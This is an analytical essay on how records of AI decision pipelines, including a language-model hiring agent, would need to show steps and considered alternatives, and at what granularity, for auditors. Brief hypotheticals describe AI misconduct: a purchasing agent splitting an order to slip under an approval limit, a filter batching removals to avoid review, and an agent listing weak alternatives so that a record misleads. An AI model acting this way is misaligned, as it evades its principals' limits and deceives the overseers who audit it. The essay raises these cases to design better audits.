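# Auditing AI decisions: what records of structure and alternatives would have to show, and in how much detail

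## Decision pipelines, audits and three kinds of transparency

A decision pipeline is the sequence of software, models and people that turns an input into a decision. Governments and companies use such pipelines to make decisions about welfare, housing, credit, immigration and jobs. When somebody disputes a decision, an investigator has to find out what happened inside the pipeline, but may have little more evidence than the outcome, a score and some timestamps. One proposed remedy would require providers (in EU law, the firms that develop an AI system) and deployers (the organisations that use it) to record how the pipeline produced each decision, which alternatives it considered and why it chose one of them, all to a stated minimum level of detail.

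Whether such a rule makes sense depends on what auditors want to find out, and on what one means by calling a system transparent.

### A hiring pipeline, step by step

An invented example will serve throughout. An employer advertises one post and receives 200 applications.

1. Reading software turns each application into a fixed set of fields: employers, dates, qualifications, skills. Anything that fits no field drops out here.
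2. A scoring model, which the provider trained on past hiring, gives each application a number from 0 to 100.
3. A language-model agent receives the job description, the fields and the scores, with the instruction to produce a shortlist of ten.
4. A recruiter looks at the ten names, changes them if need be, and approves the list.

The third step involves an agent. A language model on its own only produces text, and an agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The program gives the model a goal and some tools. The model writes which tool to use next, and the program runs that tool and returns the result. This repeats until the model writes that the task is finished. In the hiring pipeline, the tools might open an application, search all 200 for a phrase, or save a list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with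 more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, identifies this ability to act on connected systems as the difference between agents and earlier generative models. Its companion report lists auditability among ten principles for managing the risk. Before an action, the model often writes intermediate text, called its chain of thought, in which it might compare applicant 31's experience with applicant 112's.

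A run is one execution of the pipeline on one case. Here the case is the vacancy, not the individual applicant. Steps 1 and 2 process applications one at a time, but no one can understand why applicant 31 missed the shortlist without looking at the other 199 applications.

Most software already keeps a log, an automatically written list of the events in a run with their times and details. The log of step 3 might show that the agent opened application 31 at 10:42:07, opened application 112 eight seconds later, and saved a list at 10:58 that included 112 but not 31. A decision record would add that the agent compared the two for the last place, and why it preferred 112. *Atlas* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents that carry out long research tasks. It says that a linear log presents choices in sequence and leaves the reader to work out how they relate, so researchers also need to see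 what the agent set aside, why, and what came of each choice.

*Brain API* (2026) measured the gap. Its baseline was an admission log, written by a checker that receives one proposed action and records whether it admits or rejects it. The admission log was enough to answer two of six questions on average, while a purpose-built decision record was enough to answer all six. The questions included what else the system considered and whether a reader can re-derive the decision. The result is nearly true by construction, since a checker that sees only one proposal has no alternatives to report. It also comes from a system with an explicit selection rule, which is to take the top-ranked candidate that passes policy. A reader can rerun that rule from the record alone, but the hiring agent has no such rule.

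### Who audits, and what they ask

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against predefined standards. On this account, a system is auditable if its data, decisions and processes are available and traceable enough for an audit to work. It can be auditable without being explainable if the documents, logs and access are sufficient.

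Three kinds of auditor might examine the hiring pipeline. The employer's own audit or compliance team checks quality and legal compliance, and tries to catch potential embarrassments early. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard such internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely publish the results. A hired auditor is an outside firm paid by the employer or the provider. An official auditor is a regulator or, in the EU, a notified body (an independent organisation that a member state designates to assess certain high-risk systems). Customers may also audit their suppliers, so the employer could either conduct an audit or be audited.

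Their questions differ. The compliance team may want to know whether the recruiter opened any applications before approving the list. A hired firm may test whether the scoring model rates women below men with the same qualifications. A regulator handling a complaint from applicant 31 wants to know why that applicant is missing from the list. A record that serves one of them can be useless to another. A record can also look thorough but omit what an auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a dashboard that shows every prompt and tool name but no approvals or caller identities. In the hiring case, such a record would document step 3 well but leave out step 4, where a person took responsibility.

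### Creel's three kinds of transparency

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Kathleen Creel (2020) distinguishes three things that someone with unlimited access to a computer system could know about it.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Large climate models often lack it because programmers join many sub-models with local fixes that work but have no principled basis. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm. Programmers can write the same algorithm in many ways, and comparing implementations can reveal errors. When scientists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented one model with two standard cosmology packages and compared the output, they found coding errors previously unknown to the field. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program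 ran on a particular occasion, including the actual hardware and data used. For example, reading the code cannot reveal whether cosmic rays flipped bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope.

The hiring pipeline has examples of all three kinds of transparency. With functional transparency, an auditor might know that the scoring model gives higher scores for longer experience. With structural transparency, the auditor might know that the reading software calculates experience by adding up job durations, so it counts the overlap between two part-time jobs twice. With run transparency, the auditor might know that applicant 31's file arrived as a poor scan from which the software recovered only the first page.

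Creel argues that each kind can exist without the others. One of her cases is LIME, a tool that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the system's behaviour around it and listing the three or four factors that matter most. A doctor who sees "sneeze, headache, no fatigue" beside a diagnosis of flu gains some functional transparency about the diagnosis. But the linear model is not part of the diagnostic system, and the list doesn't describe the system's code or hardware.

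The philosopher Paul Humphreys held that a computation would become transparent if one could slow it down and examine each step. Creel replies that one can always trace a program's execution this way and still not understand how the steps together produce the result, or how much each contributed. With the weights and the input, one could follow an image through every neuron of a small network without learning why the network classified it correctly. So a more detailed record does not automatically give more understanding.

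Creel deliberately excludes from her taxonomy opacity caused by secrecy or by the reader's lack of expertise, though auditors meet both all the time. She considers only what a skilled person with access could know.

### Transparency to a role

*Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) defines transparency only relative to a role, such as candidate, recruiter or appeals assessor. A system is transparent to a role to the degree that its structure can settle the questions that someone in that role legitimately needs answered. These questions come from the role's rights and duties, most of which predate any AI.

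To make this precise, they model a decision process as a network whose nodes hold information and whose links are the steps that transform it. A role is a triple R = ⟨Q, S, V⟩, where Q is the set of legitimate questions, S is what the role knows about the design of the process, and V is what it can learn from actual runs. A question is a set of possible answers. A description of the system settles a question fully if it fits exactly one answer, and partly if it rules out some answers but leaves several. If the question presupposes something false of the system, no description settles it. The system is transparent to R when S settles every question in Q about the design and V settles every question in Q about particular runs.

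Another rule forbids inferring too much from partial records. Suppose the shortlist depends on the visible scores and also on some undocumented path. Someone whose role lets them see only the scores is not allowed to treat them as the route to the outcome, because the undocumented path may have produced the shortlist and the scores may have been a by-product. An auditor who has all 200 scores but no record of the agent's comparisons is in this position.

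Brännström and colleagues applied the framework in a municipality that was considering a commercial recruitment tool. They drew on documents from the municipality and the provider, and on more than ten hours of interviews with recruiters, hiring managers, technical staff and the provider's staff. In the existing process for senior posts, a recruiter and a hiring manager each scored applications on a four-grade scale and then met to agree a shortlist, but they kept no formal record of their reasons. The tool would filter candidates on hard requirements, interview them by chat, score their answers with rules and fine-tuned language models, and rank them.

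The tool's design was enough to establish that the CV did not feed into the score, because the developers had excluded it. It was not enough to establish whether a particular candidate had been scored automatically. The software scored most candidates, but the tool sent a minority to outsourced human scorers, and its output did not show which ones. The difference matters because human scorers let earlier answers influence how they scored later ones, while the software scored each answer independently. A recruiter therefore could not tell whether two candidates with the same total had been scored in the same way.

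The researchers then compared three ways of fitting the tool into the process. In the first, which relies on the tool least, it only takes in and filters applications, and people assess everyone who passes. In the second, its ranking replaces the two human scores, but the meeting still takes place. In the third, there is no meeting either, and candidates below a cut-off are rejected without any human having seen them. Three of the researchers' verdicts show how the answers change between these versions.

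| Question | Before the tool | Tool filters | Tool scores, people meet | Tool scores, no meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter: does this candidate meet the criteria? | answerable | answerable | partly | blocked below the cut-off, partly above it |
| HR manager: which steps touch personal data, and is the flow traceable? | answerable | answerable | blocked | blocked |
| Appeals assessor, from logs: did the process follow its design? | blocked | blocked | partly | partly |

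The last row shows the opposite pattern from the other two. Before AI was introduced, an appeals assessor could not check from the records whether the process had followed its design, because the informal scoring and the meeting were barely documented. Software left at least some record. A recording rule that covered only the AI components would therefore have missed the worst gap in this process.

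Partial access can also expose a problem without resolving it. In one of the paper's examples, an appeals assessor sees a rejected candidate's answers and the score for each. Two hostile answers understandably scored zero, but the rest scored uniformly low despite showing high competence. The assessor can see that something is wrong, but has no access to the scoring logic and does not know whether a human or a model did the scoring.

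After the assessment, the municipality introduced logging for informal decisions, and the provider had to disclose which candidates had gone to human scorers. These two fairly small changes improved the position of several roles at once. The verdicts call for more caution, because the researchers chose the questions and graded the answers, no integration had yet taken place, and Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that carried out the paid assessment. The framework also does not assess whether the recipient would understand an answer.

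### What "structural transparency" means here

From here on, structural transparency means access to a decision's steps, what each step passes on, and the alternatives compared along the way. For the hiring pipeline, this includes the four steps, the fields and scores passed between them, and the applicants the agent seriously considered for the ten places.

Creel uses "structural transparency" differently, to mean knowledge of the code. An auditor could have all of the code without learning which applicants competed for the last place on a given morning, which in her terms is a question about a run. Brännström and colleagues come closer to the sense used here, since their "structure" is the design of the whole process, including the people in it, but they too treat what happened in a particular run as a separate matter. Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment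 through Institutional Logics*, use the phrase for the institutional forces behind a company's choices about which values to build into its models, a sense not used here.

### From data provenance to reviewable decisions

The idea of recording a whole decision process predates language-model agents. Scientists have long kept provenance records, which document where a dataset came from and what each processing step did to it, so that others can reproduce a result. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) proposed doing the same for automated decisions. They worried that because systems feed one another across company boundaries, a faulty sensor reading in one firm's system can lead to a bad decision in another's, and by then nobody can see the connection. Records of the data flow would let an investigator trace a bad decision back to the faulty component and identify who is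 responsible for it. Their term "decision pipelines" is broader than the one used here because it also covers the effects that follow a decision.

Singh and colleagues distinguish two ways of capturing such records. With disclosed capture, the programmers write into the application what it should record. These records are targeted, but they contain only what the programmers thought to include. With observed capture, the operating system or platform records the data that flows through it, whatever the programmers intended. This misses less but produces an enormous, unselective volume of records. In the hiring pipeline, a platform could observe every file that the agent opens but not why the recruiter swapped two names, so somebody has to write that reason down by hand. The paper leaves several problems open, among them how long to keep the records, who may see them, and how far to trust them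 when they may expose the firm that keeps them to liability. A good record can also clear the firm, which gives it a reason to keep one.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, widened the focus from data to organisations. Their model is English administrative law, under which courts mostly ask whether an official followed a proper process, such as considering all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, rather than whether the outcome was right. Officials have no general duty to give reasons. Similarly, a reviewer of an automated decision can often examine who chose the model's inputs, what data went in, what came out, and what people then did with the output, without needing an explanation of the model's inner workings.

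In their framework, Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, with twelve steps in all, and ask at each step what someone may later have to account for, and to whom. In the hiring example, the framework would cover the employer's reasons for buying the scoring model, long before the 200 applications arrived. They insist on recording what actually occurs, because day-to-day practice comes to differ from the manual. They also mention discarded alternatives, but mainly for design choices such as which data to collect.

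The paper argues just as firmly against recording everything. Indiscriminate records are expensive to store, put personal data at risk and can give reviewers so much material that they see less. Records should be relevant to the account someone owes, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to their readers. How much detail to record depends largely on the word "proportionate", which the paper leaves to context. A rule that sets a minimum level of detail would have to replace that word with a criterion an auditor can check.

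### The case for a recording requirement

Put together, these strands yield an argument with six premises.

1. Auditors are entitled to ask some questions about a decision that nobody can answer without a record from the run itself. Why applicant 112 took the last place ahead of applicant 31 may be one.
2. A record of feasible detail can settle those questions. This premise concerns granularity, meaning how finely a record distinguishes one possible run from another.
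3. The record is faithful: what it states about the decision is true of how the pipeline made the decision. If it gives applicant 31's short experience as the ground, then short experience was the ground.
4. The record is complete: it contains everything that it should contain, and nobody has removed or altered entries since. A record can be true in every line and still omit a third applicant whom the agent weighed.
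5. Auditors can obtain the record and use it. They have the legal right, the technical means, and enough time and skill to find what matters in it.
6. The benefit of keeping such records justifies the cost, including the cost to the privacy of the 200 applicants.

Therefore lawmakers or standards bodies should require providers and deployers to keep decision records at a stated minimum level of detail.

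## What counts as an alternative the system weighed

The log of the hiring pipeline shows that the agent opened applications 31 and 112 and later saved a list with only 112 on it. This does not establish that the agent weighed 31 as an alternative to 112. It may have compared the two line by line, or it may have opened 31, found an unfamiliar job title and moved on. In a looser sense, the other 198 applicants were also alternatives. A rule that requires employers to record "the alternatives considered" has to specify whether this covers only the applications the agent compared, every application it opened, or the whole pool.

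### Four sets of options

Suppose the employer adds a filter between steps 1 and 2 that removes any application with an empty driving-licence field. Three of the 200 applications are scans that the reading software cannot open. The filter removes 37 of the other 197, and the scoring model scores the remaining 160. The agent opens 24 of these and writes comparisons of 14.

| Set | Meaning | In this run |
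|---|---|---|
| Available | everything the employer could have chosen | 200 applicants |
| Generated | options the system put into a form it could choose from | 197 |
| Removed by rule | options a rule took out before any comparison | 37 |
| Compared | options the system set against one another | 160 by score, 14 in writing |

The last row has two numbers because the pipeline compares applicants twice, once by sorting the scores and once in the agent's text. A record has to show which comparison it covers.

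Applicant 77 has a licence but mentioned it only in the cover letter, so the field stayed empty and the filter removed the application. A record of the agent's comparisons could be accurate about all 14 people and still omit 77. Applicant 77 has no score, so the table of scores wouldn't help either. An auditor who tested the 160 scores for bias might find none even if the filter removed women at twice the rate of men. A list of the 37 removals would be enough for 77's case, but it wouldn't help with applicant 31's.

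From here on, "candidate set" means the options a system generated and compared before it chose. The 37 removed applications fall outside it, so the record must list them separately, with the rule that removed each one.

It can also be unclear what counts as one option. The agent has to choose a list of ten applicants, not a single person, and 160 applicants yield more than two quadrillion possible lists, which no system compares in full. The agent instead judges applicants one by one or in pairs, and may never consider whether the ten make a sensible group. If the hiring manager later asks why nobody on the list speaks German, the relevant alternative is a list that includes a German speaker, and the record may not contain one.

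### Where the options come from

A ranking model is the easiest kind of system to record. It scores every candidate that reaches it, and a sort puts the scores in order. The employer can store 160 scores, the model's version and the cut-off in a few kilobytes. That record covers the whole comparison, since the sort uses nothing else, but it doesn't explain why each applicant got that score.

The alternatives weighed are harder to identify for a planner, which works out a sequence of actions. It starts from the present situation, lists the possible actions, predicts where each leads and repeats the process from there, so the possibilities branch like a tree. Five possible actions at each of ten steps make 9,765,625 complete plans. Planners avoid generating most of these in full by abandoning a branch as soon as it looks hopeless, which rejects thousands of plans at once. A usable record might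 keep the options at the first step, the best result the planner found under each, and the reason for abandoning each large branch.

A language model has no built-in list of options. When asked for a shortlist, it may write out several candidates and compare them, and the program can save that text. The options it wrote may not be the ones that determined its answer, which is a question of faithfulness. If the model produces ten names without writing a comparison, the auditor can have only the input, the output and the model's settings.

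A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each point it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks one. These probabilities are easy to save, but the tokens they cover are mostly not alternatives the model weighed. At most points the competing tokens are different wordings of the same thing, such as "applicant" and "candidate". Sentences that state opposite decisions can also begin with the same token, such as "the".

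Token probabilities correspond to the options themselves only when the decision fits into one token. For example, a program might ask the model to reply A for applicant 31 or B for applicant 112, and the model might give A a probability of 0.43 and B 0.55. These figures measure how likely the model was to write each letter, not how strong it judged each applicant to be. If the model has just written a page in favour of 112, B will have a probability near 1 even if the model judged the two applicants to be almost equally strong.

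The employer could also run step 3 fifty times and count the lists that include applicant 31. This would show what the agent could have produced, which again is not what it weighed when it made the decision. But if 31 makes the list in 24 of the fifty runs, applicant 112 got the place partly by luck, which a written reason probably wouldn't reveal.

### Why this and not that

Which alternatives are worth recording depends on the question being asked, not on the four sets alone. Some philosophers have long argued that "why?" usually means "why this and not that?"

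*The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (van Fraassen, 1980) shows that the answer to a why-question depends on the alternatives considered. Adam ate the apple rather than the pear because Eve offered him an apple, but explaining why he ate it rather than refusing it requires knowing his motives. Van Fraassen therefore defines a why-question by three things: a topic Pₖ, a contrast-class X = {P₁, …, Pₖ, …} of alternatives that includes the topic, and a relevance relation R, which fixes the kind of reason the questioner wants. An answer has the form "Pₖ in contrast to the rest of X because A", where A is a reason of that kind. The question presupposes that the topic is true and every other member of the class is false. So one can ask why 112 rather than 31 took the last place, but if 112 and 140 both made the list, one can't ask why 112 made it rather than 140.

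In one of his numerical examples, ten possibilities start with a probability of 0.099 each. New information lowers the first to 0.090 and the other nine almost to zero. The information helps explain why the first came about rather than the others, even though it made the first less likely. Similarly, the agent might check references and lower everyone's score, but 112's the least. A record with only the winner's figures would show that the check counted against 112, but not that it counted more against the others.

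*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews the philosophical and psychological work and adopts Peter Lipton's terms "fact", for what happened, and "foil", for what the questioner expected instead. Lipton argued that a contrastive question is usually easier to answer than a plain one, because the answer only has to cover the differences between fact and foil. To explain why a program labelled an image a beetle instead of a spider, one can point to the six legs and ignore the eyes and wings. Explaining why it labelled the image a beetle at all would require all the causes. Likewise, two years of experience may be enough to answer "why 112 rather than 31?", while answering "why 112?" requires describing the entire pipeline. This is a good argument for recording alternatives, since a short record can answer a contrastive question completely.

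But different people have different foils in mind. Applicant 31 wants a comparison with whoever took the tenth place, and applicant 77 wants to know why the pipeline removed the application instead of scoring it. A regulator may want to compare the actual list with the one the pipeline would have produced without the filter. Miller notes that even "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may have infinitely many foils: she could have left it closed, opened the window or let Michael do it. Nobody can list every foil in advance, but the employer can keep records, such as everyone's scores and the rule behind each removal, that let an auditor construct many of the contrasts later.

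Sometimes the records an auditor needs lie outside the run. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) separates "why P rather than Q?", where Q is hypothetical, from "why P but Q?", where Q happened in another situation. Applicant 31 might ask the first question about this vacancy. But if the same employer shortlisted Applicant 31 for a similar post last year, the second question is the natural one, and an auditor would need comparable records of both decisions to answer it.

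Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber object to the claim that all why-questions are contrastive. They hold that some are about a plain fact and have to be answered with an unbroken chain of causes. An investigator who wants to know how three applications went unread is probably asking such a question. A record of the steps would be enough to answer it, and a list of alternatives would not help.

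### Three ways of recording options

*Brain API*, by independent researcher Alexander Chernov, describes software that takes a goal and picks a service to carry it out. In its running example, a compliance officer wants a regulatory report on a dataset. The software gathers every service that could write one. A rule on where the data may go then removes a US-hosted service, a rule on personal data removes a cheap cloud model, and a scoring function ranks the rest. The resulting "decision artifact" should contain the goal, the versions of the rules, the circumstances at the time, the candidates before and after filtering, the chosen plan, the rejected alternatives with a reason for each, and the evidence for the ranking. The design therefore separates the options removed by rules from those compared by score, as the hiring record would have to.

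Chernov compared this record with an admission log on six questions:

1. Did the system admit the request?
2. Which service carried it out?
3. What else did the system consider?
4. Why did it reject each rejected alternative?
5. Was there an alternative that complied with the rules?
6. Can a reader re-derive the decision from the record and check it?

The log was enough only for the first and fourth. For the sixth, Chernov re-derived all ten decisions from the artifacts alone. But each decision had only two candidates, which came from an outside library of rules for software deployment. One complied with the rule and the other broke it. The filter removed the one that broke the rule, so there was nothing left to rank. The paper lists ranking and candidate generation among the stages it did not measure. In the one artifact it prints in detail, the rationale consists of the winner's name and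 a score of 2.00, and the circumstances are missing. The experiment is decent evidence that software can record why a rule removed an option, which is what applicant 77 needs, but it provides very little evidence about cases like applicant 31's, where an option lost a comparison.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) does record the options that were compared. It extends a standard format for provenance records to cover AI agents, with a metal 3D printer as its example. For each layer, a physics model predicts the results of the possible decisions, and an analysis routine scores them. A language model, GPT-4o, then picks one based on the scores, its earlier decisions and any guidance from users. The software stores the scores as inputs to the agent's decision and links them to the prompt and the response. One sample query covers the agent's decision for layer 2, the score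 options it had and its reasoning.

Here the options exist as data before the language model sees them, so the list does not depend on what the model writes. The hiring pipeline could do the same by saving the 160 scores as an input to step 3. But the presence of candidate 31's score in the prompt doesn't establish that the agent weighed candidate 31, and any option the model generated itself appears only in its response. Souza and colleagues demonstrated their queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's. The real workflow's live link between sensors and simulation was still under development. They did not measure how well the answers matched the agent's actual deliberation.

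The companion report to the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out a principle of auditability, which requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions. It tells agent developers to log reasoning traces, including how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. It does not define a rejected plan, so the term could cover a plan that a filter blocked, one that the model dismissed in half a sentence and one that it worked out in full. Google's guidance, which the report cites, asks for intermediate reasoning steps only where feasible.

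### An option nobody generated

Suppose the agent looks for experienced managers by searching the applications for "project manager". Applicant 58 did the same job under the title "programme lead", so the search misses 58 and the agent never opens the application. The record of the agent's written comparisons can be true and complete without 58, because the agent never compared 58 with anyone. An auditor could find the omission only from a record of how the agent generated its options, meaning the search phrases, the results and the files it opened. An ordinary log of tool calls often includes these.

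Other options never enter the system. The employer could have advertised the post again or interviewed only six people, but the instruction was to provide ten names. Chernov's fifth question has the same weakness, because if the software fails to find a suitable service, its record will make it look as if no compliant alternative existed. Records can show that nobody considered an option, but judging whether somebody should have considered it requires a standard from outside the record.

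### Weak options listed for show

A record can also list many alternatives and still mislead. Suppose it states that the agent preferred applicant 112, who scored 71, to applicants 9, 54 and 188, who scored 12, 17 and 8, but omits applicant 31, who scored 70. Every statement in the record is true, but it makes a close choice look easy. Miller distinguishes an explanation from a justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good but need not describe how it was made. An agent instructed to name three rejected alternatives will probably name three, whether or not they were serious contenders.

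An auditor should look for the outcome's nearest rival and pay little attention to how many alternatives are listed. Van Fraassen gives no exact formula for how far a reason favours the outcome over its alternatives, but he says it depends on the lowest odds of the outcome against any alternative and on how many alternatives stand at those odds. Adding hopeless candidates changes neither. Lipton's advice, as Miller reports it, was that the fact and the foil should have largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. Applicants 112 and 31, for example, went through the same steps and diverged at the last one.

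An auditor who trusts a system's scores can easily use them to check which alternatives it weighed. But when a language model both generates the options and judges them, there is no independent ranking to check against. The auditor would have to propose a strong alternative and see how the system handles it.

### The duty to study alternatives in US environmental law

American courts have dealt with both problems for decades under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). For infrastructure projects, the government must prepare a statement that identifies significant environmental effects and alternatives that are technically and economically feasible, according to Bloomberg Law's *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* (2025).

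Official guidance once divided the alternatives much as the hiring example does. According to *Questions and Answers About the NEPA Regulations* (1981), an agency had to explore all reasonable alternatives rigorously and briefly explain why it had eliminated others from detailed study. In January, the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) confirmed the removal of the regulations behind that guidance, but the statute still requires agencies to consider alternatives.

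In a case about a power station at Seabrook, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (1979) found no single rule for how many alternatives an agency must study, or of what kind. It quoted the Supreme Court's remark that an environmental impact statement need not include every alternative "conceivable by the mind of man". A later ruling in the Environmental Law Reporter (1995) tied the range of alternatives to the nature and scope of the proposed action. *The NEPA/EIS Issue* describes the courts' "rule of reason", which requires enough information for a reasoned choice but not an exhaustive discussion.

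Such a standard leaves room for argument. Kirsch and Rippy (1991) analysed *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey*, a case about which alternatives an agency must consider. They thought the appeals court's opinion appeared, on its surface, to reject the regulations, and proposed a reading that would reconcile it with earlier cases. In 2016 the same court held that the Fish and Wildlife Service had failed to consider a reasonable range of alternatives before issuing a permit affecting endangered Indiana bats, as *Union Neighbors United, Inc. v. Jewell* (2020) recounts. The Service had left out a serious rival to the plan it approved, an economically feasible alternative that would have harmed fewer bats.

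The Supreme Court has since told judges to interfere less. In May 2025 it ruled 8–0 that a lower court had not given an agency the deference such cases require, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Farella Braun + Martel's *Reason Rules in Seven County SCOTUS Decision* quotes the ruling, which protects an agency's choices about feasible alternatives if those choices fall "within a broad zone of reasonableness".

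For AI decisions too, "reasonable range" is a better test than a count, and brief reasons are enough for options that a rule removed early. But NEPA obliges agencies to look for alternatives, whereas an agent that considered only one option could comply with a recording rule alone by recording that one. Opponents of a railway can usually see what else the government might have built, but applicant 58 doesn't know which phrase the agent searched for. The Supreme Court also defers to agencies on how much detail to put in their statements. A recording requirement with a stated minimum would take that choice away from the employer, so its drafters would have to decide in advance how much detail is enough.

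## Granularity, and how a minimum could be defined

To set a minimum level of detail, drafters need a way to tell when one record is more detailed than another. The number of entries is a poor measure of detail, because ten thousand entries about the agent's tool calls might not show whether the recruiter opened a single application.

### Records as a way of sorting runs

A definition from software engineering carries over to records of AI decisions. In *Log20*, Zhao, Rodrigues and colleagues (2017) sought the best places in a program to put statements that write log entries. They group together all the possible paths through the program that would produce identical logs. Someone who has only the log can work out which group the actual path belongs to, but not which path within the group it was. Their example is a short program that finds the largest of three numbers and can follow nine paths.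 A log statement on the line that updates the maximum sorts these paths into four groups by how many times the line runs, from zero to three. Adding a second statement on the line that compares each number with the maximum separates all nine.

The same idea works for decision records, with runs in place of paths. A cell is a group of runs that would all leave the same record.

- One record is finer than another if each of its cells lies inside one of the other's cells, and it splits at least one of them.
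- A record settles a question if, within each cell, the answer is the same for every run.
- The minimum granularity for a set of questions is the coarsest sorting that settles all of them.

Let Q be the set of questions and q(x) the answer to question q in run x. The minimum record puts runs x and y in the same cell exactly when q(x) = q(y) for every q in Q. Only one sorting meets this condition. Any record from which every question can be answered must separate x from y whenever some answer differs, so each of its cells must lie within a cell of the minimum record. The definition assumes that the entries are true, and whether they are is a separate problem.

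### Three facts, eight runs

Suppose a simplified pipeline rejects an applicant if their score falls below a cutoff or a rule against long career gaps applies. The recruiter may open the file afterwards, but this doesn't affect the result. Three yes-or-no facts describe each run: the score was below the cutoff (a), the gap rule applied (b), and the recruiter opened the file (c). That makes eight possible runs. Each row below covers two of them, one where the recruiter opened the file and one where they didn't.

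| Score below cutoff (a) | Gap rule applied (b) | Outcome | Would removing the gap rule have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | goes forward | no |
| yes | no | rejected | no |
| no | yes | rejected | yes |
| yes | yes | rejected | no |

A log that records only outcomes divides the eight runs into two cells, one with the six rejections and one with the two runs in which the applicant goes forward. An auditor can tell from this log that the gap rule didn't apply to an applicant who went forward, but not whether it applied to one who was rejected, because it applied in only four of the six rejections.

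Suppose an auditor is entitled to ask whether the gap rule applied and whether the recruiter opened the file. Each question has two possible answers and all four combinations can occur, so the minimum is four cells of two runs each.

The minimum rises to six if the auditor asks a third question, whether removing the gap rule would have changed the outcome. Where the rule didn't apply, the answer is no whatever the score, so those two cells stay whole. Where it did apply, the answer depends on whether the score was too low anyway, so the other two cells each split in two.

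The pipeline was the same throughout, and only the questions changed. The minimum level of detail therefore depends on the questions being asked, and nobody can determine it from the technology alone. Counterfactual questions raise the minimum because they make more facts relevant. An auditor can establish that the gap rule applied without looking at the score, but also needs the score to establish that the rule made a difference.

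More cells don't always make a record finer. The four-cell record has twice as many cells as the outcome log but doesn't determine the outcome, because an applicant whom the gap rule didn't reject may still have had a low score. If the auditor asks about the outcome as well as the other three questions, the minimum is all eight cells. In practice the employer would store the three facts, which takes three bits. The minimum is a test of whether a record is detailed enough, and the employer can use any format that meets it.

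Zhao and colleagues also measure how much a log leaves unresolved, using entropy:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / p(Lₓ)]

Here p(x) is the probability of path x, and p(Lₓ) is the total probability of all the paths that produce the same log as x. If the eight hiring runs are equally likely, an auditor with no record faces 3 bits of uncertainty. The outcome log leaves about 2.2 bits, the four-cell record 1 bit and the six-cell record half a bit. This measure is sensible for programmers who don't know what will break next, but it would make a bad legal minimum because it counts every distinction equally. A record of the score and the recruiter's click leaves 1 bit, as the four-cell record does, but an applicant who asks about the gap rule would get no answer from it.

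### Five dimensions of detail

"More detail" can mean at least five different things in the full hiring pipeline.

| Dimension | Coarser record | Finer record | Question that needs the finer record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of step | one entry for the agent's whole task | one entry per tool call | Did the agent open application 31? |
| Fields per step | tool name and time | search phrase and results as well | Did the search return applicant 58? |
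| Time resolution | the day | the second | Did the recruiter open any files before approving the list? |
| Detail of options | the ten names chosen | the 14 applicants compared, with grounds | Whom did applicant 112 beat to the last place? |
| Cases or totals | 37 applications removed | which 37, and why | Did the filter remove applicant 77? |

Detail in one dimension doesn't make up for a lack of it in another. *Auditable Agents* gives the example of a log that shows every database call but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct any of the actions. Zhao and colleagues note that the order of log entries is often unreliable when several processes run at once, so a field that names the earlier output a step used can be more useful than a more precise timestamp.

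The choice between cases and totals is less simple than it looks in the table, because neither record necessarily contains all the information in the other. An auditor can count a list of 37 removals but can't recover the list from the count. However, to find out whether the filter removed women at twice the rate of men, the auditor also needs each applicant's sex, which the employer may have good reason not to keep with the applications. A table of removals by sex, without names, would answer that question but not applicant 77's.

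Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies of agent logs and found that the logs are detailed in some dimensions and sparse in others. Developers commonly record inputs, outputs, timings and context, which running software exposes anyway. Fewer record the agent's stated reasoning or the permissions under which it acted, because someone has to deliberately attach these to the action. Interactions between agents are also often missing, even when the log covers what each agent did on its own. Wang and colleagues conclude that a detailed log is not necessarily sufficient evidence.

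### Splitting one action into several

When a rule applies to each step separately, whether an action complies can depend on what counts as a step. Suppose a company's purchasing agent may spend up to 10,000 euros without a manager's approval, and it places three orders of 4,000 euros each. Every order passes the check, but the total of 12,000 euros exceeds the limit. An auditor with a separate record of each order would see three compliant purchases, even if the records gave more precise times or longer descriptions of the goods. To distinguish one purchase split into three orders from three unrelated purchases, the record needs a field that links the orders, such as the request they all serve.

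The hiring pipeline has the same weakness. If a person had to review any step that removed more than 20 applicants, the filter could remove its 37 in batches of 19 and 18.

Financial law deals with this by applying limits to linked transactions as well as single ones. Under Article 80 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), a law against money laundering, traders may accept cash only up to 10,000 euros, whether in one payment or in several "which appear to be linked". AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, had to define linked transactions for the regulation's separate rules on when businesses must check their customers. The draft in its *Consultation Paper on Criteria and Thresholds* (2026) counts transactions as linked if, among other signs, their origin, destination and purpose are identical or similar. A record that omits the purpose of each order would make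 that test much harder to apply.

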